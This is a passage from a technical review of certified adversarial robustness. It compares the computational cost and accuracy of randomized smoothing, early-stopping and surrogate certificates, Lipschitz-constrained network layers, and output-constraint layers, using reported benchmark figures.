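| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
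| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |

A large radius takes many runs because the operator has to show that dissenting votes are extremely rare. They must be rarer than 1 in 741 for a radius of 3σ, 1 in about 32,000 for 4σ, and 1 in 3.5 million for 5σ. With α at one in a thousand, showing that an event is rarer than 1 in m takes about 6.9 × m runs in which it never happens. A radius of 3σ therefore needs at least 5,100 runs, 4σ needs 218,000 and 5σ needs 24 million. Raising the confidence adds far fewer runs than raising the radius, because lowering α to one in a million only doubles these numbers.

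The last column shows a different reason to limit the number of runs. If the true share of votes for other classes is 1%, no number of runs can certify a radius above 2.33σ. Going from 10,000 runs to 100,000 multiplies the computation by ten but adds less than 4% to the radius.

An operator can also reach a larger radius by adding more noise, since R is proportional to σ. With 100,000 runs, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.25 is 0.95, but a radius of 1 is possible at σ = 0.5, where it equals only 2σ. But noise destroys information, so accuracy falls. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Their best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A change of length 1 can move a single pixel value across its full range, or a thousand values by eight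 brightness steps each.

### The cost in 2019 and the effect of faster hardware

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using 100,000 runs per image on one consumer graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours.

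A prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues ran the ImageNet classifier on 100 noisy copies of each image and returned the most common class only if it led clearly, which took 0.15 seconds per image. The accuracy was 65%, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 1,000 copies it abstained on 4%, and with 10,000 on 1%. An attacker can raise the abstention rate by altering an input until the top two classes are nearly tied.

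The runs are independent, so an operator with 100 graphics cards could certify an ImageNet image in little more than a second, though the total work would still be 110 card-seconds. A faster card reduces that total, but it also speeds up the uncertified model by about the same factor. Certification still takes 100,100 runs where an ordinary prediction takes one, so faster hardware alone leaves this part of the efficiency gap unchanged.

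Small devices often cannot process many copies at once. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* gives robots and vehicles as examples of systems that need a certificate on the spot but lack the memory and computing power to run the copies in parallel. On such devices, the wait for a certificate grows almost in proportion to the number of runs.

### The base classifier has to tolerate noise

The theorem covers every base classifier, but the certificate is useful only if the classifier labels noisy images correctly. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a distance of 194, while 100,000 runs can certify a radius of at most 1.9. A network trained only on clean photographs often misclassifies such noisy images.

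Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with added noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without this step on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. So anyone who wants to certify an existing model usually has to retrain it or put a denoiser, such as an off-the-shelf diffusion model, in front of it.

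A single noise level, σ, also suits some inputs better than others. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ depend on the input. If σ varied freely, the proof would fail, because an attacker could change σ by altering the input. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant within the certified region.

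One system uses smoothing twice. The first smoothed network chooses the noise level σ from a fixed set of values and certifies that no small change to the input would alter the choice. The second classifies the input with that σ and certifies the class. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two, and each certificate uses half of the permitted error probability. At a radius of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. The extra runs that recover this accuracy add about 60% to the computation at inference.

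### Stopping early

Many inputs do not need all the runs in a fixed budget. The ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues used a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5. That radius is only 0.28σ, which requires p = 0.61. If every vote agrees, 14 runs are enough to prove this at α = 0.001, not counting the runs used to choose the class. The rest of the budget matters only for inputs with closer votes.

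However, an operator cannot watch the votes and stop when the result looks good, because the formula for the lower limit assumes that the number of runs was fixed beforehand. Each additional look is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real majority, so the probability of an invalid certificate rises above α.

Researchers have found several ways around this. In 2022, *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* introduced an adaptive scheme for when the operator fixes the target radius in advance. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, published the same year, sets the number of runs separately for each input and limits the resulting loss of radius. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences, which are lower limits on p that hold simultaneously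 after every run.

*Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein, 2026) uses a related tool called an e-process, which works like a gambler's bankroll in a game that is fair or unfavourable if the certificate is invalid. The bankroll starts at 1. If the certificate is invalid, the chance that the bankroll ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, so an operator who sees it reach 1,000 can stop and issue the certificate at α = 0.001.

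A simple version for the radius of 0.14 bets that p is above 0.61. Suppose a forecast for this image puts p at 0.95. Each vote for the leading class multiplies the bankroll by 0.95/0.61, or about 1.56, and each vote against it multiplies the bankroll by 0.05/0.39, or about 0.13. If every vote is for the leading class, the bankroll passes 1,000 after 16 runs. With one dissenting vote, it takes 22 runs. With a poor forecast of 0.7, it takes 51 runs even if every vote agrees.

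The forecast affects how many runs the operator needs, but a bad forecast cannot invalidate the certificate as long as it does not use future votes. *Halt Fast!* gets its forecasts from a small trained network that takes each image as input. Even if the network is wrong, the guarantee remains pointwise and holds with the chosen probability, as in ordinary smoothing.

Cullen and colleagues report a 20-fold reduction in runs compared with traditional methods, with similar certification performance. That would cut 100,000 runs to 5,000. The savings come from small radii and clear votes, and they cannot be this large at every radius. If p were exactly at the threshold, n votes would all agree with probability pⁿ, so any rule that issued a certificate after fewer runs than the sampling limit allows would be wrong too often. Even with the best possible stopping rule, a radius of 3.8σ takes nearly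 100,000 runs.

Stopping early also saves computation on inputs that will never pass. An operator can stop after a few hundred runs if the vote is close, because withholding a certificate is always sound. Cullen and colleagues propose allocating runs according to the risk in each application. This reduces the computation used on unstable inputs, which also use the most computation in verifiers.

### Replacing the runs with a calculation

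*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* goes further by introducing a method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, that replaces the runs on noisy copies with a single run on the clean input. The method then calculates approximately how noise would affect the result.

The calculation first treats all layers before the last as linear near x, so noise ε changes their output by Jε, where J is the matrix of their slopes at x. Combined with an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, this gives an approximate normal distribution for the class scores. The calculation then converts that distribution into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Finally, it draws many random samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the leading class has the highest probability, and computes a lower limit from that count just as ordinary smoothing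 does from votes. Each sample is a list of numbers, one per class, so drawing it takes far less computation than running the network.

The team reports that this cuts the time per input by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on two small devices, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. The saving on ordinary hardware is smaller than replacing tens of thousands of runs with one might suggest, because finding the effect of J takes additional passes through the network and a large graphics card can already process noisy copies in batches.

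Whether the result is a pointwise certificate depends on the approximations. The lower limit accounts for chance in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but the greater risk is that the distribution itself gives the leading class too much probability. More draws would then only make the wrong number more precise. The paper offers a theoretical justification for its certificates, but the approximation it starts from is meant for small noise, and with σ = 0.25 a noisy CIFAR-10 picture typically lies about 14 away from the original.

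A classifier with one input shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it answers A between −0.1 and 0.1 and B everywhere else, and its scores are flat near zero. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, only 16% of noisy copies fall in the range for A, so the true majority vote is B. The linear approximation has a slope of zero there, so it predicts that noise has no effect. The calculation would wrongly certify A unless the uncertainty in the weights happened to compensate.

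The reported accuracy also calls for some caution. The team says that the method certifies more than ordinary smoothing and does not need training on noisy images, but its own plots show that networks without such training do badly in an actual vote. With 100,000 runs, ordinary smoothing estimates p almost exactly, and p alone does not justify a larger radius than the one ordinary smoothing gives. If the calculation gives a much larger radius than the vote does for the same network and noise, it has most likely overestimated p. An operator could check this by running the full vote on a sample of inputs.

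### Learning to predict the vote

RRISE, Park and colleagues' method, also replaces the vote with one pass but includes such a check. The operator first runs the full vote on each training image and records how the votes split. A second network, the surrogate, starts as a copy of the base classifier and learns to predict this split from the clean image alone. In use, the surrogate's highest predicted share, s, replaces p.

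The surrogate can overestimate, so the operator measures by how much on M calibration images not used to train it. For each image, a full vote gives a lower limit on the true probability of the surrogate's chosen class, and subtracting this limit from the surrogate's estimate s gives the overestimate. The operator chooses an allowance d that covers nearly all of these overestimates. With 999 calibration images and a 1% tolerance, for example, d is the 990th smallest overestimate. The certified radius for any later input is σΦ⁻¹(s − d).

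Because the same d applies to every input and s cannot exceed 1, no input's radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − d). If d were 0.06, this limit would be 1.55σ, about the radius that 100 unanimous votes can certify.

Park and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β − γ, if s − d is above one half, the surrogate gives the same answer as the smoothed classifier and the smoothed classifier keeps that answer throughout the radius. Here β is the error allowed in each calibration vote and γ is the share of overestimates that d may fail to cover. The probability is over the random choice of calibration images and of the new input, so the guarantee is marginal, and for a particular image the radius may be wrong every time.

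The guarantee also assumes that the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration images and is independent of them, which is not true of an image that an attacker has altered. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and a small change to its input might raise s or change its answer. The proof covers the smoothed classifier around a clean image, so it would support a claim about a fixed set of clean test images. A certificate from ordinary smoothing lets an operator rely on the classifier's answer even if the input may already have been tampered with, but this proof does not by itself justify relying on the surrogate's answer in that case.

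Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing on their image benchmarks, using one pass per query instead of up to 10,000. The savings offset the up-front computation after about 100,000 queries, or about a billion runs at 10,000 runs per query. A busy online service might handle that many queries in a day, while a hospital scanner might take years.

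### A proxy that holds under attack

Zargarbashi and colleagues deal with altered inputs directly. Their method, ProxC, still chooses the class by the smoothed classifier's vote but replaces the certificate with a proxy, a quick test that approves or rejects an input. A simple proxy approves an input if the network's highest score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold with a calibration set of unlabelled clean images held out from training.

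A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an altered input whose predicted class differs from that of the clean original. The method keeps the rate of false approvals below a tolerance α (for instance, 5%) for every possible change within the radius. Only the clean original has to resemble the calibration images.

Zargarbashi and colleagues extend the guarantee from clean images to altered ones by applying the smoothing formula to the error rate itself. If the error rate for noisy copies of a clean image is e, then with σ = 0.5 and radius 0.14, altering the image can raise it to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + 0.28). An average rate of 2.7% on clean images can therefore rise to at most 5% under attack. The variant with the least calibration work uses the most permissive threshold that meets the 2.7% limit. With 999 calibration images, this allows 26 errors, because the formula counts one extra error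 for the unseen input. Another variant runs the full smoothing certificate on the calibration images and can use the results to set the threshold.

Their ImageNet results at radius 0.14 are below. End-to-end cost includes the 50 runs that choose the class, which certification-only cost leaves out.

| Method | Guarantee | Images certified | Runs for certification only | Runs end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
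| Randomized smoothing | Pointwise | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | Marginal | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC with fallback | Marginal | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

The proxy alone reduces the work of certification by a factor of 1,950, but ProxC as a whole needs only 39 times fewer runs than ordinary smoothing because it still has to take a vote. The factor of 39 is the relevant one for an operator choosing between the two. ProxC still takes 51 runs, compared with one for an uncertified model, and it certifies about 14 percentage points fewer images than smoothing does.

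The 5% tolerance is a share of all inputs, including those that the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 56.11% of inputs and 5% of all inputs are false approvals, almost 9% of its approvals are false. The guarantee also does not apply to each group of inputs separately, so a kind of image that makes up 2% of the inputs could receive a false approval every time without exceeding the limit. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate can be higher with a particular set, though larger sets make this less likely.

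In fallback mode, the system runs the full smoothing certificate on every input that the proxy rejects. This recovers the images that the proxy alone would miss and raises the certified share to 72.35%, which is 2.29 points more than smoothing achieves. The difference equals the error that Zargarbashi and colleagues list for the proxy, so it apparently consists of images that the proxy approved and smoothing would have rejected. The guarantee therefore remains marginal, even though many of the images have been through the full procedure.

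The fallback saves much less, using 829 runs instead of 2,000, a factor of 2.41. Certification took 779 runs on average, so about 40% of the images needed the full 1,950. Each of those images takes 2,001 runs in total, one more than ordinary smoothing, so an attacker can eliminate the saving by repeatedly sending inputs that the proxy rejects.

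## The view that the cost can be removed by building in a sensitivity limit

Designers of Lipschitz networks build in a limit on sensitivity, which avoids both the search that verifiers carry out and the repeated runs of smoothing. If a network can amplify a change in its input by at most a known factor L, its Lipschitz constant, then the scores from one forward pass are enough to compute a certificate. Brau and colleagues argue that no other known guarantee takes so little computation. In their account, the designer must build a network whose L is known and train it so that the correct class scores well above the others.

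### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the list of class scores is a function of the input with Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance. Changing the input by δ then moves the list by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. To change the prediction, this movement has to close the margin M, the winner's lead over the runner-up. The shortest movement that does so lowers the winner's score by M/2 and raises the runner-up's by M/2, a distance of √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2. An input change shorter than M/(√2 L) cannot move the scores that far, so the certified radius is

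R = M / (√2 L).

If the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.2 and L = 1, the margin is 0.8 and the radius is 0.8/1.414, or about 0.57. At that distance an attacker could at most tie the two scores at 1.6. The other classes are further behind, so they don't affect the radius. Computing the certificate takes one subtraction and one division after the forward pass. It applies to the individual input and has no sampling error. Under maximum distance the divisor is 2L instead of √2 L, because each of the two scores can move by the full L‖δ‖.

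As with the linear classifier, a wide margin alone does not indicate stability. Brau and colleagues plotted a network with L = 1 on the same picture where ResNet-56 lost a margin of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07. The network's margin was only 0.34, but this was enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

In smoothing, if p is the winning class's share of the votes, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input, whatever the base classifier. The smoothing radius is therefore also a margin divided by a sensitivity limit, but the operator has to estimate the margin by sampling.

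### Why the limit is useless on an ordinary network

Every network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant L, but finding it exactly is NP-hard. The usual shortcut is to multiply the layers' constants, which gives an upper bound on L. The constant is 1 for ReLU, and for a linear layer it is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) describes this bound as typically pessimistic and derives tighter ones from the way activations interact across layers.

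The product is too large because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer triples horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Each has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but together they stretch every change by a factor of 1.5. After ten such pairs, the product is about 3.5 billion and the true constant is about 58, so a certified radius based on the product would be about 60 million times too small.

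Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They only rotate or reflect a vector, which preserves its length, so the product of the constants of twenty orthogonal layers is exactly 1. Nearly orthogonal matrices work almost as well. If twenty layers each stretch every direction by a factor between 0.95 and 1, the product of their constants is at most 1 and the true constant is at least 0.36, so the linear layers make the radius at most 2.8 times too small.

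The nonlinear steps can still shrink changes, since ReLU discards every negative value. Many designers therefore use MaxMin, which only reorders values, putting the larger of each pair first, and so keeps the length of the vector the same.

Even when L is known, a network trained in the ordinary way may classify images correctly by margins too small to give useful radii, so developers change the training loss. One common loss adds a penalty when an image's margin is below √2 Lε, where ε is the target radius, and the penalty equals the shortfall. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the required margin is 0.71, so an image with a margin of 0.8 incurs no penalty and one with a margin of 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.41. Calculating the penalty adds almost nothing to training time, and the extra computation comes from keeping L fixed while the weights change.

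### Three ways to impose the limit

The oldest approach adds a penalty to the training loss. Parseval Networks, a method from 2017, penalises the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which are equal when the weight matrix W is orthogonal. With suitable settings, each step on the penalty changes a stretch factor s to s(3 − s²)/2, so a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.975. Repeating this to convergence after every weight update would take too much computation, so developers stop after a few steps, while the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality. The finished layers run exactly like ordinary ones, but they are only roughly orthogonal. If twenty layers each had a constant of 1.05, the product would be 2.65 and the radius would shrink by the same factor.

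Reparameterization makes the limit exact. The developer trains free parameters θ and computes the weights from them with a formula, W = Φ(θ), that gives a constant of at most 1 for every θ. One such formula, the Cayley transform, takes a matrix A in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and returns (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has one free number, a. Setting a = 0.5 gives the rotation matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Every other value of a gives a different rotation.

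An ordinary optimiser can adjust θ freely, but training has to evaluate Φ for every layer in each forward pass and differentiate through it in each backward pass. After training, the developer computes W once and stores it, so a dense layer, which connects every input to every output, takes no more work to run than one in an unconstrained network.

Some formulas take much less computation than inverting a matrix. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) only rescale the columns of an unconstrained matrix. They divide each column by the square root of the sum of the absolute values of its dot products with every column, including itself. For the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the divisors are √2 and √3. The rescaled matrix lengthens no vector, though it shrinks vectors in one direction to 0.41 times their length. If the columns are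 perpendicular, the result is exactly orthogonal, and training tends to bring the columns close to perpendicular.

The third approach changes the optimiser rather than the network. Training starts from orthogonal weights. Each update removes the part of the gradient that would destroy orthogonality, then moves the weights along the manifold (the curved surface) of orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, this amounts to adjusting an angle. Inference and the forward and backward passes are the same as in an ordinary network, but each update needs an extra matrix operation per layer, such as a matrix exponential. A method called projUNN reduces this work by approximating the gradient with a simpler matrix. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found a version that acts directly on convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that a layer slides across an image. LipNeXt, a 2026 design,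 replaces those kernels with fixed shifts of the image.

*Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) presents a design for maximum distance that needs no constraint. It replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with the largest absolute difference between the inputs and the weights, plus a constant. Changing every input by at most r changes this output by at most r, whatever the weights are, so any stack of such neurons has L = 1. These networks are hard to train because only the input with the largest difference affects a neuron's output, and nearly all gradients are zero. The team therefore used smoothed approximations of the gradient. With two ordinary layers on top, their network reached 35.42% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about the same as the 35.84% that Melis and colleagues reported five years later for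 certified training.

### What one forward pass contains

Convolutions are harder to constrain than dense layers because neighbouring positions of the kernel overlap. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven constructions that differ in how much computation they need at inference. Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) and BCOP both produce an ordinary kernel that the developer can store. CPL and SLL build the nonlinear step into the layer and apply two convolutions where an ordinary layer applies one.

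Skew-orthogonal convolutions (SOC) cannot be stored as small kernels. They apply the matrix exponential to a convolution by summing a series that begins with the input, the convolved input, and half of the twice-convolved input. The implementation uses 5 terms in training and 12 at inference. Twelve successive 3×3 convolutions cover a window of 25×25 pixels, so a single equivalent kernel would need 625 weights per pair of channels instead of 9. Applying it would take nearly six times as many multiplications as running the twelve small convolutions, so the layer computes the series again for every input.

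The remaining two constructions, Cayley and LOT, work with spatial frequencies. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate small matrix product at each frequency, and both constructions make each of these matrices orthogonal. The developer can store the matrices, but converting them back would give a kernel as large as the image, so each layer runs a Fourier transform and its inverse on every input. The number of multiplications remains moderate, but these layers need much more memory than an ordinary convolution. For a layer with 64 channels on 32×32 images, an ordinary 3×3 kernel has about 37,000 weights, while a Cayley layer stores about 2.1 million numbers and a LOT layer 4.2 million.

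Another design, the Sandwich layer, needs two Fourier transforms and two inverse transforms. *LipKernel* (2024) removes them by constructing the kernel directly. The paper reports significantly faster inference than with Sandwich layers, but slightly lower accuracy and robustness.

Prach and colleagues gave all seven constructions the same architecture, loss and optimiser, and limited training by time rather than by epochs (passes through the training set). The table shows each construction's work per input and the number of epochs it completes on CIFAR-10 in two hours on one A100 graphics card. The epoch counts come from the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024).

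| Construction | Work per input in each layer | Epochs in 2 hours, about 1.6 million parameters | Epochs in 2 hours, about 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | one convolution | 837 | 83 |
| BCOP | one convolution | 127 | 24 |
| CPL | two convolutions | 836 | 194 |
| SLL | two convolutions | 735 | 79 |
| SOC | about twelve convolutions | 371 | 77 |
| Cayley | Fourier transform and inverse | 356 | 17 |
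| LOT | Fourier transform and inverse | 222 | none listed |

The differences widen with network size. CPL completes 2.3 times as many epochs as Cayley in the small network and 11 times as many in the large one. The work of an ordinary convolution grows with the square of the number of channels, while the work of most formulas that enforce the limit grows with the cube. CPL and SOC avoid this cubic growth. For Cayley and LOT, the work also grows with the number of pixels, and LOT completes only 11 epochs at 25 million parameters. The table has no row for an unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much slower all these constructions are than ordinary training.

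The fastest layers at inference did not certify the most images. In the appendix's ranking of 27 networks by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14, two SOC networks come first and two CPL networks next. The best network with AOL layers is thirteenth and the best with BCOP layers fourteenth. Getting certificates with exactly the running time of an ordinary network therefore means losing some certified accuracy. Choosing SOC means running about twelve times the convolutions in a forward pass, which is still far less work than smoothing usually takes.

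The comparison also excluded some designs that failed in practice. In Sandwich layers, the training signal shrank from about 0.2 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first as it passed back through the network. ECO is orthogonal in theory, but the team measured Lipschitz constants above 1 in the layers produced by its published code.

### Certifying every pixel of a street scene

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "person", to every pixel of an image. It is a demanding test of running time because a certificate has to cover about a million predictions at once. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* compares a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a standard convolutional network for this task, with an unconstrained version.

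The training overhead depends heavily on the batch size, the number of images processed between weight updates. On 128×128 photographs of pets, the Lipschitz network took 2.36 times as long per batch as its unconstrained counterpart with 30 images, and 1.09 times as long with 100. The team attributes the change to the formula for the weights, which runs once per update however many images the batch contains. That explains only part of the drop, because the added time per batch also fell, from about 108 milliseconds to 22. If it had stayed at 108, the larger batch would have taken 1.43 times as long as on the unconstrained network. The graphics card probably ran some of the extra work in parallel when the batch was larger. The overhead is small only for developers with enough memory for large batches.

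The certificate relies on the attacker having one budget for the whole image. A total input change of at most ε moves the scores of all the pixels together by at most Lε. Changing the prediction at a pixel with radius R uses up R² of a total budget of ε². With ε = 0.1, an attacker can therefore flip at most 25 pixels of radius 0.02, but as many as 250,000 of radius 0.0002, about a quarter of a 1024×1024 image. The program sorts the correctly labelled pixels by radius and counts how many fit into the budget, starting with the smallest radius. This takes very little time compared with the forward pass.

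The team compared this with SegCertify, a smoothing method from 2021, on street scenes from the Cityscapes benchmark. The percentages are the share of pixels that were both correctly labeled and certified.

| Radius | Method | Passes per image | Time per image | Certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.80% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 59.8 s | 53.48% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 62.1 s | 83.13% |
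| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.34% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 60.3 s | 38.91% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63.3 s | 84.84% |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster, so a vehicle could use its certificates while driving, whereas smoothing is too slow for that. But the forward passes account for only a small part of that factor. Going from 60 passes to 120 added only 3 seconds, so most of each minute was spent on statistical tests for a million pixels. Faster code for those tests would reduce the advantage, and the passes alone give a factor of 80 to 120. Smoothing also certified 7.5 percentage points more pixels at the larger radius.

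Part of that difference comes from the networks, because SegCertify ran on an unconstrained DeepLabV3. When the team applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network on the pet photographs, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each photograph to certify more than the Lipschitz bound.

A fast network can still have weak certificates. In a test on endoscopy images, a small Lipschitz network for detecting polyps took about 0.05 seconds per forward pass, fast enough to assist a surgeon during the procedure. At a radius of 0.1, however, the certificate guaranteed only that an attack could not make the network miss more than 61.2% of the polyp pixels.

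The same sensitivity limit can support other guarantees. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability on average, but an attacker can shift the scores so that the right class drops out. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use L to bound the shift and add every class that it could have removed, though the guarantee still holds only on average over inputs. They report negligible extra computation on benchmarks up to ImageNet, whereas earlier methods relied on smoothing or verifiers.

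### Why attention has no finite constant

These results all come from convolutional networks. Transformers, which dominate language processing, use attention layers, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token in a sequence, such as a word or image patch, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weight of one token in another's average grows exponentially with the product of their values, so changing the input changes both the values and the weights.

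Take three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, s and −s, and set all the layer's trained weights to 1. The first token's products with the three values are all zero, so it averages them equally and its output is 0. Now change the first token from 0 to a small number h. Its products with the others become hs and −hs, which shifts the average towards s, and its output becomes approximately

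h(1 + 2s²)/3.

The layer amplifies the change by a factor of 1 when s = 1, by 67 when s = 10 and by 6,667 when s = 100, so no single L covers every s. If the values are known to stay within a fixed range, a finite constant exists, but it grows at least with the square of the range, and such constants multiply across a transformer's many layers. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, has a similar problem. It divides by the spread of a token's values, so its amplification grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

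Brau and colleagues describe several substitutes. One replaces the product of two tokens with the negative of their squared distance, which gives a finite constant that worsens as the sequence gets longer. Another rescales the attention scores during training. LipsFormer, a design from 2023, replaces each component that causes the problem. In attention, it uses the cosine of the angle between two tokens, multiplied by a scale factor.

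The cosine cannot exceed 1, so large values alone can no longer make the layer concentrate on one token. With a scale of 1 and 100 tokens, no token can receive more than about 7% of the weight. A scale of 5 allows more than 99%, but it also makes the weights more sensitive to the input, which raises the constant again. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. So far, researchers have used Lipschitz-bounded transformers mainly to make training more stable.

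### The objection that accuracy pays for the speed

Critics of this approach can accept every timing above and still object that the sensitivity limit lowers accuracy. Limiting how strongly a network responds to small input changes also limits its response to the small differences that sometimes separate two classes. On Cityscapes, the most accurate Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3 labelled 92.07% of pixels correctly, against 94.41% for the unconstrained version. The average overlap between predicted and true areas, which gives every class equal weight, fell further, from 64.55% to 51.80%. Even this network's predictions were too fragile for meaningful certificates, so the researchers certified less accurate networks instead.

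Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained variants of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.14 | Accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | no certificate | 0.28% |
| Adversarially trained | 86.99% | no certificate | 61.88% |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
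| L = 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |

The sensitivity limit L affects what the network learns, even though rescaling a finished network's scores leaves its radii unchanged. The training loss converts score differences into probabilities, and with L = 1 the scores cannot differ enough to produce high confidence. Training then keeps widening the margins of easy images instead of correcting the hard ones. Raising L to 4 improves both clean and certified accuracy. Beyond that, clean accuracy continues to rise but certified accuracy falls sharply.

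LiST, the team's method, adjusts L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. L settled at about 35, with a clean accuracy of 86.59% and a certified accuracy of 34.52%. A version also trained for wider margins had the highest certified accuracy in the experiment, 63.06%, but its clean accuracy was 76.93%, 16 points below the ordinary network's.

Some of the loss in certified accuracy comes from loose bounds rather than fragile predictions. At L = 128, the certificate covers less than 1% of images at radius 0.14, but the network withstood attacks on almost a third of images at a radius more than three times as large. Adversarial training does better under attack than any of the Lipschitz networks, and only those with L = 128 exceed its clean accuracy. An operator who doesn't need a proof would therefore have little reason to choose a Lipschitz network from this table.

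In principle, such networks need not lose this much. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that networks with L = 1 can approximate any function with L = 1, at least when the output is a single number. The loss seems to come from training. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that these networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it, whereas large ordinary networks usually fit theirs easily.

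Hu, Leino and colleagues also found, in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), that leading Lipschitz networks underfit, so they added large orthogonalized dense layers at the end. One such network, listed in the technical appendix, has 49 million parameters, a clean accuracy of 87.0% and a certified accuracy of 78.1% at radius 0.14. It performs much better than anything in the table above, and its clean accuracy is about six points below that of the ordinary ResNet-18. But it has several times as many parameters as a ResNet-18, and they trained it with additional images from a diffusion model. They recovered accuracy by using more computation in training and in every forward pass.

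## Other guarantees by construction and what they cost to run

An operator may need a network to guarantee more than stable predictions. A network that schedules power stations has to stay within the limits of the grid, and one that flies a drone has to keep it away from obstacles. Designers can meet such requirements with a final layer that corrects the output, or with an extra function used to prove a controller safe before deployment. Theorists have also shown how to construct networks that are easy to certify. These designs differ mainly in when the extra computation takes place.

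### Layers that correct the output

Suppose a network outputs two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and the application requires y₁ ≥ y₂. If the raw output is (3, 5), a constraint layer can replace it with the nearest point that meets the requirement, (4, 4). This step is a projection onto the feasible set, the set of all outputs that meet the constraints. For a single linear constraint a·y ≤ b, the projection has a simple formula:

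y − a × max(a·y − b, 0) / ‖a‖².

In the example from *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024), a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The excess a·y − b is 2 and ‖a‖² is also 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) from (3, 5). An output that already meets the constraint passes through unchanged. The guarantee holds for any weights, and a and b can vary with the network's input.

Adding the constraint y₁ ≤ 3.5 rules out (4, 4). The nearest feasible point is now (3.5, 3.5), but in general no single formula gives the nearest point, because it depends on which constraints end up exactly at their limits. An iterative method can project onto each constraint in turn. The first round goes to (4, 4) and then to (3.5, 4), which violates y₁ ≥ y₂ by 0.5. Each further round halves the violation, so it falls below 0.001 after ten rounds. More rounds bring the output as close to feasible as the operator likes, but it is still slightly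 outside whenever the method stops.

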